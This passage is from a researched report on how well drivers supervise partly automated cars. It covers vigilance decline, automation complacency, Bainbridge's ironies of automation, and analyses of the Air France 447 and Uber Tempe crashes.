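In their review, Liang and colleagues propose that earlier takeover requests, which give drivers more time to act calmly and settle, improve the outcome only up to a point. They describe the relation between time budget and outcome as an inverted U. The outcome is poor when the time budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time. It improves as the budget grows past the takeover time and leaves a buffer for the manoeuvre, then peaks and slowly declines. They intend the curve as a guide for time budgets that adapt to the driver.

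Fairly good evidence suggests that lengthening a very short time budget improves driving after a takeover, although Weaver and DeLucia found that evidence weak when they pooled it. Drivers with too little time hit the obstacle before they can steer round it, and in most experiments that compared very short budgets with longer ones, people drove better with the longer ones.

The falling half of the curve has much less support, and Liang and colleagues present the curve as qualitative and still to be tested. They list nine studies that tested more than one time budget. Six recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they tested, so they could not have found the point where outcomes begin to worsen. The other three recommended a shorter budget, but this may be because the extra seconds brought no further benefit, not because drivers did worse with more time.

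One of those three, by Wan and Wu, is the most useful test because it included budgets of 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. According to Soares and colleagues, the probability of a crash fell as the budget increased, then stayed near zero above ten seconds.

This fits Liang and colleagues' expectation that safety remains high after the peak. Their outcome measure also includes comfort, satisfaction and efficiency, which they expect to decline. The location of the peak therefore depends on how much weight each part receives. If lengthening the budget from 10 to 40 seconds left the crash rate unchanged but lowered drivers' satisfaction from 8 to 6 out of 10, a combined score would fall, while a score based on crashes alone would not change.

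Even the decline in comfort is uncertain. In an experiment by Yin and Pan that the review cites, older people preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15 seconds. Tanshi and Söffker, however, judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

A very early takeover request could still be dangerous if drivers mistook it for a false alarm and ignored it. Liang and colleagues attribute this concern to Huang and Pitts, but the Huang and Pitts experiment in their reference list tested only warnings of four and seven seconds, which are too short to show whether drivers ignore very early requests. A better test would give people many early requests over several weeks, let most of the predicted problems resolve themselves, and count how often drivers stopped responding.

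## Why do people who only watch lose attention and skill?

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. Despite their training and motivation, they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. A driver using Level 2 automation has a similar job, watching for something that almost never happens.

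### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 moves, according to Shalev in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

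*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly for the rest of it. This fall is called the vigilance decrement. In later experiments on many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. After a 10% decline, someone who started by catching 90 signals in 100 would catch 81, so their misses would nearly double, from 10 to 19.

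A half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone call after an hour, encouraging people to try harder, also restored it for a while. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but interruptions and feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline.

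### Did they miss it, or decide not to report it?

Suppose a driver supervising automated steering feels the car drift towards the lane marking. This could be the start of a failure or an ordinary wobble. A driver who does nothing may be unable to tell the two apart, or may suspect a failure but want to be surer before grabbing the wheel. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by distinguishing "sensitivity", the ability to tell signals from non-signals, from the "criterion", the amount of evidence a person wants before responding.

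We can model the driver's impression of each drift as an amount of evidence that the system has failed. This evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless drifts and d′ for real failures. The driver intervenes when the evidence exceeds a criterion k. The driver therefore catches a share Φ(d′ − k) of the failures and intervenes needlessly in a share Φ(−k) of the harmless drifts, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

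| Driver | d′ | k | Failures caught | Harmless drifts with a needless intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the trip | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, more reluctant | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Later, less sensitive | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |

The reluctant driver and the less sensitive driver catch the same share of failures, but they can be told apart by their false alarms. Reluctance reduces false alarms, while poorer sensitivity increases them if the criterion stays halfway between the two averages.

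*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains why it is a problem that people in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms. In an easier task, with sensitivity d′ = 4 and response criterion k = 3, the observer catches 84% of signals and raises about 1.3 false alarms per 1,000 harmless events. If k rises to 3.5, detection falls to 69% and false alarms fall to about 0.2 per 1,000. If d′ falls to 3.5 instead, detection also falls to 69%, but false alarms stay at 1.3 per 1,000. A researcher who sees one false alarm, or none, can't tell whether the observer has become less sensitive or more reluctant to respond.

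Psychologists have disagreed about this since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory blamed observers' growing reluctance to report signals and Jane Mackworth and Taylor blamed their falling sensitivity to them. By the late 1970s, most of the evidence favoured reluctance. Sensitivity seemed to fall only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard they remembered. Then See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, in many kinds of task.

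Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this apparent loss was an artefact of having so few false alarms. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included creatures without four legs, which were easier to confuse with the targets and produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared the targets with only these confusable words, people became more reluctant to respond over time but no less sensitive. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they counted all the words. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never declines.

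Observers may also stop attending for a while, and then they neither detect signals nor raise false alarms. One recent analysis found that reluctance to report signals, poorer sensitivity and such lapses all increased during a watch. Klein and Feltmate report that when other researchers applied the same method to a large earlier data set, lapses replaced the loss of sensitivity as the better explanation.

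Lapses are the most worrying of these for a human fallback. A driver who is reluctant to respond will still react to a large enough drift, and a clearer display may help a driver who is less sensitive to signals. But a driver whose mind is elsewhere for a tenth of the trip will miss about a tenth of brief, unannounced failures, however obvious they are.

### Too much work or too little?

One family of theories holds that watching is exhausting because the observer has to keep making difficult judgements without a rest, which uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, support this with experiments in which performance declined more over time on more demanding tasks, and with evidence that lack of sleep makes the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*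 adds experiments in which performance fell more when a watch required both spatial and verbal working memory, the short-term store for information in use, than when it required only one.

The opposing theories hold that watching is too easy, so people get bored and begin to respond mindlessly or think about something else. In studies that support these theories, people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks at once, and they reported more unrelated thoughts the longer they watched. They also did better when researchers made the task more varied or engaging.

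These theories have opposite implications for design. Designers should reduce the demands on drivers if supervision exhausts them, but give them more to do if it bores them. The German insurers' advice to give tired drivers a task during conditional automation fits the boredom theory.

Both could be right at different levels of demand. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, performance declined markedly under a low or high mental load but not under an intermediate one. Other researchers have not always been able to repeat this result. Older experiments on complex displays also gave conflicting results. Jerison found that when people watched three displays, their performance declined from the first signal, while Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline. However, Adams's observers still missed many signals.

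In newer theories, mental resources do not run out. According to the resource-control account, people have as much mental capacity at the end of a watch as at the start, but they gradually lose control over it, and more of it goes to their own thoughts. Another theory is that the mind keeps weighing the value of watching against whatever else it could be doing. This would explain why an interruption or a reward can quickly restore performance, which is hard to explain if a resource has run out. However, rewards in one experiment helped only briefly.

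None of these theories is generally accepted. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, September 2026) still lists the cause of the decrement among the field's central open problems, and *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) also reports no consensus. Klein and Feltmate doubt that a single explanation will ever cover all the results. An engineer therefore can't calculate from theory how attentive a driver will be after 40 minutes in a particular car, and has to measure it.

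### Does it happen in real work?

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where missing a signal harms nobody. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looks for the decrement in ordinary hospital work. It covers 360 experts in England who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, and compares cases read early in a session with cases read later.

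When the experts read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours, the share of cancers they found did not fall. Their average time per woman dropped from 73.7 seconds to 55.1, and the share of women they called back for further tests dropped from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman. In signal detection theory terms, the experts became more reluctant to report a cancer, but the cases they stopped reporting were nearly all false alarms.

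In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on, so the result did not depend on which cases came first.

Before this, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could find only four studies of the decrement in real work:

- A brief wartime report found that radar operators got worse after 30 minutes when searching for submarines and after 45 when searching for aircraft.
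- A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline.
- Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.
- Radiologists in Norway found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, about 5% fewer over the first 100 cases, while their false alarms fell by 19%.

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that researchers cause the decline in attention by making people keep watch in artificial tasks. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines in realistic studies of automated driving and military surveillance. Klein and Feltmate report that jumping spiders also respond less over time in a similar task, so the effect is unlikely to be only a reaction to a tedious experiment.

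The English study shows that rare signals alone don't cause a decline. About 1% of the women had a cancer that the experts found or that came to light within three years, and Mackworth's pointer skipped about 1% of the time. But the experts had to make and enter a decision about every woman, typically every 36 seconds, and they chose their own pace and breaks. A driver supervising automation makes no such decisions and can't pause the traffic. The driver's job is therefore more like watching Mackworth's pointer than like the experts' work, although only studies of drivers can show how large the decline is on the road.

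### Trusting automation that usually works

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who had only one task and no reason to think anyone or anything else was watching for them, a supervisor of automation has other tasks and a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how this affects monitoring. Complacency here means checking a system less than one should because one assumes it is working.

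Their 40 participants used a simple flight simulator in two experiments. In one, they steered with a joystick to keep a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while automation monitored a set of gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, with 24 people.

In every ten-minute block, 16 faults appeared on four gauges. The automation corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and fix each of the others. For some participants, the automation corrected the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

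Everyone began by detecting the automation's failures at about the same rate. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation was constant were detecting far fewer failures than people whose automation varied, who soon caught more than 80%. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the group used to constant automation improved but did not catch up.

The participants had been told to concentrate on steering and fuel, so "complacency" may be a harsh word. But both groups were told this, so it can't explain the difference between them. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very well whether the automation was constant or not, so the problem was how they divided their attention. Drivers who use a phone or talk to someone have to divide their attention in the same way. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of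 this research, concludes that experts are also prone to complacency and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

Participants with constant automation detected about the same share of failures whether it missed two faults in every ten-minute block or seven, so the experiment does not show that people monitor better automation less well. But both versions were far less reliable than a commercial product. Even the better one missed 12 faults an hour. If a car made one serious mistake every 1,000 hours, a driver who used it for 300 hours a year would see one about every three years and four months.

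A better system gives its supervisor less practice at catching failures and less reason to look for them. Vigilance research also finds that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. This drop in detection can cancel out an improvement in the automation. Suppose the automation catches 9 of every 16 faults and its supervisor catches 80% of the rest. Together they catch 91.25%. If engineers improve the automation to catch 14 of every 16, but the supervisor's share drops to 30%, they still catch 91.25%.

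These numbers are invented, and a large enough improvement in the automation will outweigh any loss of attention. If the automation caught 999 faults in 1,000, it and the supervisor would together do better than either pair in the example, even if the supervisor were asleep. But nearly all the safety would then come from the automation, and a proof that depends on the supervisor catching the last fault in 1,000 depends on someone who hardly ever sees a fault.

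### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained why this difficulty goes beyond attention. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where operators watched an automatic process and took over when it went wrong. Her argument rests on six premises:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with whatever remains, including abnormal situations.
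2. Manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when.
3. People can recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing the results.
4. Good decisions require an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build.
5. Nobody can keep watching effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.
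6. Operators have to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

Automation takes away the practice and awareness that a person needs to take over from it. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Operators who controlled a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, including the confidence that they could take over if they had to.

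She also describes how automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a car might steer slightly to offset the pull of a tyre that is losing pressure. The driver would notice nothing until the system could no longer compensate, and would then have to take over a car that was already hard to control.

The premise about attention now looks too strong, since the radiologists in England kept up their performance for more than two hours. But they were making decisions all that time, and Bainbridge says a supervisor no longer does that. Her premise about building a picture of the process may also apply less strongly to driving, because a driver can take in a road much faster than an operator can take in a chemical plant. The drivers in Leeds needed about 40 seconds, not half an hour, for their steering to settle.

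She thought that operators could still serve as backups for slow failures if they practised, and proposed that they control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. But she held that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

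### Out of the loop

Bainbridge supported her premises mostly with reasoning and examples from industry. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested part of her argument in the laboratory. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The experiment compared five levels of control, from fully manual to fully automated. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

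People who had been using automation took longer to decide after the failure, and the effect was greatest with full automation. Judging by their answers to questions about the situation, people under full automation were slower because they understood less of what the relevant information meant, though they had perceived it about as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

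This supports Feng's point that a camera can record where drivers look but not what they have understood. However, the experiment measured how fast people made navigation decisions, and a delay in those decisions doesn't show how much later a driver would brake.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to see what changes as automation does more of the work. With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and workload tended to fall. But people performed worse when the automation failed, and they were less aware of the situation.

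The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from helping a person interpret information to choosing what to do. A system that highlights a pedestrian on a display is therefore safer in this respect than partial or conditional automation, in which the car chooses its own steering and speed.

Eighteen experiments is a small number for such a general conclusion, particularly as they came from different fields and did not all measure the same outcomes. Many laboratory experiments also use students who have only just learned the task. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports no such trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Experienced professionals may be able to stay involved in ways that novices cannot. Most drivers have plenty of experience driving but very little supervising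 a car, so it is unclear which group they resemble.

### Which skills fade?

Skill doesn't disappear in minutes. In another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did the simulator tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one task over to automation for ten minutes, and then took it back. Over four cycles, they performed about as well after the automated period as before it. Any loss of skill in drivers or pilots would have to build up over months or years.

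Airline pilots are a good group for studying the loss of attention and skill, because many have spent years supervising autopilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying in routine and unusual situations, and asked them what they were thinking about.

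The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

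This supports Bainbridge's premise about knowledge better than her premise about manual skill. But the researchers did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had lost. The link with mind-wandering also doesn't show that mind-wandering caused the problems. The pilots may have kept their manual skills because they had learned them thoroughly before relying on automation. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A similar problem could arise with drivers who use automation as soon as they pass their driving test.

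The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how a handover can fail when the crew do not understand the situation they are taking over. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. According to the final report by the French accident investigation agency, the BEA (2012), the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

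The false speed readings that started the emergency lasted less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft manually or to follow the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They may therefore never have had the skills they needed, rather than having lost them through disuse. Because the autopilot flew the aircraft in ordinary cruise, they had little chance to discover whether they had those skills.

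## What happens when the automation fails without warning?

A partially automated car that fails to recognise a stopped lorry can drive straight towards it without sounding an alarm. In a silent failure like this, the driver has to notice the problem and start the takeover, as well as control the car afterwards.

Once a danger becomes visible, the driver must realise that the car will not cope and then start steering or braking while a crash is still avoidable. Most takeover experiments sound an alert, which nearly eliminates the time drivers need to realise this. Without an alert, that can take a long time, because a car that is about to brake looks the same from the driver's seat as one that is not. Engineers can't solve this by giving drivers more time after a takeover request, because the car never issues one.

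*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "silent failure" only for malfunctions, not for known limitations that the manual describes, such as an inability to detect some objects in the lane. But in both cases, if the car gives no warning, the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

A driver may look straight at a hazard and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a track near Gothenburg. The automation seemed almost perfect because a safety driver hidden in the back seat was driving.

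The experimenters had told the drivers to supervise throughout and intervene when necessary, and had warned them that the car might not handle objects in the lane. They also sent reminders to drivers who looked away too much. Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and got reminders about that too.

At the end of the drive, a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, lay in the lane. Drivers could first see it from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it until suddenly changing lanes about three seconds before impact. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

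Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but they did not prevent these crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues later reanalysed the videos and broke down the results:

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Hands not required on the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
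| Rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust in the automation | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. About half of those who crashed never began to steer, and none of them braked.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected and what the car could do. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the experimenters had told them it might not. Drivers therefore have to see the obstacle and also understand that they need to act.

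The link with trust is less certain than the table suggests. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who had just hit an obstacle may have remembered expecting the car to stop. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, but the true crash rate among such drivers could still be as high as 11%. The drivers also knew they were in an experiment, with no other traffic and a soft obstacle, so some might have hesitated less on a real road.

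Attention still mattered, even though nearly all the drivers were looking at the road at the end. An earlier analysis of the same drivers, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road in the preceding half-hour.

### Why drivers wait

Drivers with high and low trust noticed the situation at about the same time. In both groups, the median driver first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, for example by leaning forward to see better. But the median low-trust driver began steering 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and the median high-trust driver only 1.10 seconds before. At 70 km/h, that is 37 and 21 metres from the object.

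Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by how drivers respond to "looming", the growth of an object in their field of view as they approach it. The object's growth rate, relative to its current size, is roughly the closing speed divided by the distance. At constant speed, this equals 1 divided by the seconds left before impact. The object was growing by about 52% a second when the median low-trust driver steered, and by about 91% a second when the median high-trust driver did. Drivers who expect the car to brake may wait through more looming before they act.

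Pipkorn and colleagues cite a similar result for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. When it failed without warning and the car in front braked, drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect their own car to slow down by itself.

A driver who waits for the automation to act may be behaving sensibly. If the car has braked correctly for the last 500 obstacles, it will probably brake for the next one, and intervening every time would defeat the purpose of the automation. But the driver can be sure the automation has failed only when little time is left.

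Drivers show similar delays in simulators. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed. A driver supervising the automation has less reason to act early, because slowing down early is part of the automation's job.

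### Do hands on the wheel help?

Pipkorn and colleagues found no sign that requiring hands on the wheel made drivers steer sooner. With the requirement, the median driver began steering 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.58 seconds without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from requiring drivers to hold the wheel. Researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 28% to 14%. But the crash rate was slightly higher among drivers who had to hold the wheel, so the results give no reason to expect a large benefit in this situation.

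Holding the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly than when it continues towards an obstacle. In an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, described by Pipkorn and colleagues, the automation let the car drift out of its lane without warning. More drivers intervened successfully when the system required them to put their hands on the wheel if they ignored reminders to look at the road. A driver holding the wheel may feel an unexpected movement and resist it by reflex, but a car that continues towards an obstacle produces no such movement.

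### Modelling the first moments of a takeover

Once the driver acts, a car might be able to predict whether the takeover is going badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a model for this purpose in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*. They argue that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel are only weakly associated with a safe takeover.

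Their model is a simulated driver that has learned to drive by trial and error but has three human limitations. It misjudges distances, it gives extra weight to objects that are approaching quickly, and its steering and pedal movements take effect after a delay of up to two seconds. The error in judging a distance r has a standard deviation of

σ(r) = min(√(σ₀² + (k·r)²), σₘₐₓ)

where σ₀ is the error at close range, k sets how fast it grows with distance, and σₘₐₓ is its upper limit, reached at 150 metres. If σ₀ is 0.5 metres and σₘₐₓ is 5 metres, the typical error for a car 60 metres away is about 2 metres. A delay of half a second matters more at 100 km/h, since the car covers 14 metres in that time.

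As a driver takes over, the program simulates driving with many combinations of these limitations and compares the results with the person's actual driving. It gives more weight to the combinations that match best and uses them to predict the next few seconds. If the predicted path is dangerous, the car could correct the steering or braking.

Sun and colleagues tested the model with 41 people in a simulator that prompted them to take over before roadworks. The model identified more of the dangerous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that did not adapt to the driver. The participants were 20 to 35 years old and well rested, so the model may do less well with the drivers who need help most.

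The model also needs information that is missing in a silent failure. It infers the driver's limitations from their steering and braking, so it has no data on a driver who has not yet touched the controls. A car that has failed to recognise an obstacle would also have difficulty predicting that its driver is about to hit it.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in emergencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

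| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
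| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second, without an alert | Kept looking down |
| About 1 | Continued to hold back from braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged as the operator took the wheel | Began to steer left, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected the woman in time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

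Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the software suppressed hard braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator to this. If the system still could not avoid the crash within its braking limits after the delay, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

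The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, but the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

In effect, Uber relied on the operator as both monitor and backup. According to records from a video-streaming service, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

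About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could therefore take over when alerted, at least in a situation that was not an emergency. In the fatal failure, the alert left her only 0.2 seconds, too little time to avoid the crash.

NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The company had removed or omitted several protections:

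- **Volvo's emergency braking.** Uber switched off the car's built-in collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.
- **A second operator.** Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.
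- **Regular checks on operators.** Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. When they did, they found 18 people breaking the ban on phones in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse. But the system would not have needed the operator to be watching, and Uber had switched it off in the situations where she was most likely to look away. She had driven the route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all, which is the kind of experience that encourages complacency.

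After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking, and stopped suppressing its own system's braking in emergencies. It also simulated the crash with newer software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Most of these changes made the system less dependent on a single attentive person.

### Thousands of successful interventions

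The Tempe case involved only one operator, and the Gothenburg drivers faced a situation designed to catch them out. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, by Fridman and colleagues at MIT (2019), examined how people supervised Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on ordinary trips. Cameras recorded the drivers, who used Autopilot for 34.8% of the miles they travelled.

The researchers reviewed 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was disengaged and found 8,729 "tricky situations", when something challenging was happening. Several people discussed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that the driver had done so in every case. The researchers called this "functional vigilance", which includes choosing when to use the automation as well as noticing when it needs help.

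This is serious evidence against the idea that drivers inevitably stop paying attention. If the 8,729 cases were independent, the failure rate in such situations would be at most about one in 2,900 (with 95% confidence), compared with more than one in four drivers in Gothenburg.

Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of cases and responded promptly to a problem that had already begun in 4.5%, according to a summary by Rei in *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. The other 4.9% fell into another category. The post gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations. One participant commented below it that he had learned Autopilot coped badly just after the crest of a hill. A driver who knows this can take over before the crest and avoid having to respond to a sudden failure.

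Anticipation makes driving safer, but only for problems the driver has learned to expect. Only about 390 cases tested how drivers responded once a problem had begun. With no failures in 390 independent cases, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 130.

According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Fridman and colleagues suggested that the drivers may also have stayed alert because Autopilot made frequent mistakes. They also acknowledged that their drivers were unusually interested in technology, that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers, that behaviour might change over a longer period, and that their measure might not correspond to safety.

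The Drive adds that some participants were Tesla owners recruited through flyers and online forums, and that the short-term participants had passed a background check and received extra training. The critic who wrote the article discloses a dispute with Fridman, but these recruitment details would matter whoever reported them. People who volunteer to be filmed may also be more careful than average.

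Interviews with drivers in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) give some support to the idea that visible mistakes keep people involved. The drivers used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. Several said they intervened immediately when they disliked its spacing, timing or choice of manoeuvre, and some compared using it to supervising another driver.

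Another MIT study examined where drivers looked around the time they chose to switch Autopilot off, on 290 occasions. Input's *Tesla's Autopilot makes drivers less attentive to the road* reports that they paid less attention to the road with Autopilot on. This is consistent with the finding that drivers responded in time, because a driver can look away more often and still look back before every problem, although with a smaller margin for error.

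### What crash records leave out

Investigators write reports about crashes, but usually nobody records the driver who notices a mistake, turns the wheel and carries on. This makes it hard to tell from crashes how reliable drivers are. If N silent failures occur and drivers catch a share h of them, the number of crashes is

C = N × (1 − h)

If regulators learn of 20 crashes, drivers may have caught half of 40 failures or 99.9% of 20,000. The crash reports would look the same whether drivers were nearly useless as a backup or very good. Someone who reads only about crashes will tend to underestimate drivers.

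Studies that film ordinary driving can miss failures of attention. Fridman and colleagues counted successful interventions, but their data contained no crashes, and they looked for tricky situations among the times when Autopilot was disengaged. A driver who missed a hazard and was lucky might not have disengaged Autopilot, so that lapse could have gone uncounted.

The sample was also small for estimating a crash rate. The Slashdot summary gives a total of 323,384 miles, which implies about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. With no crashes in that distance, the true rate could be as high as one per 37,500 miles.

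A manufacturer could combine both kinds of evidence by recording every intervention in its fleet and simulating what the car would have done without it. Many interventions would prove unnecessary because the car would have braked a moment later. The rest would give an estimate of N and h, but the estimate would depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

### What happens on public roads over time

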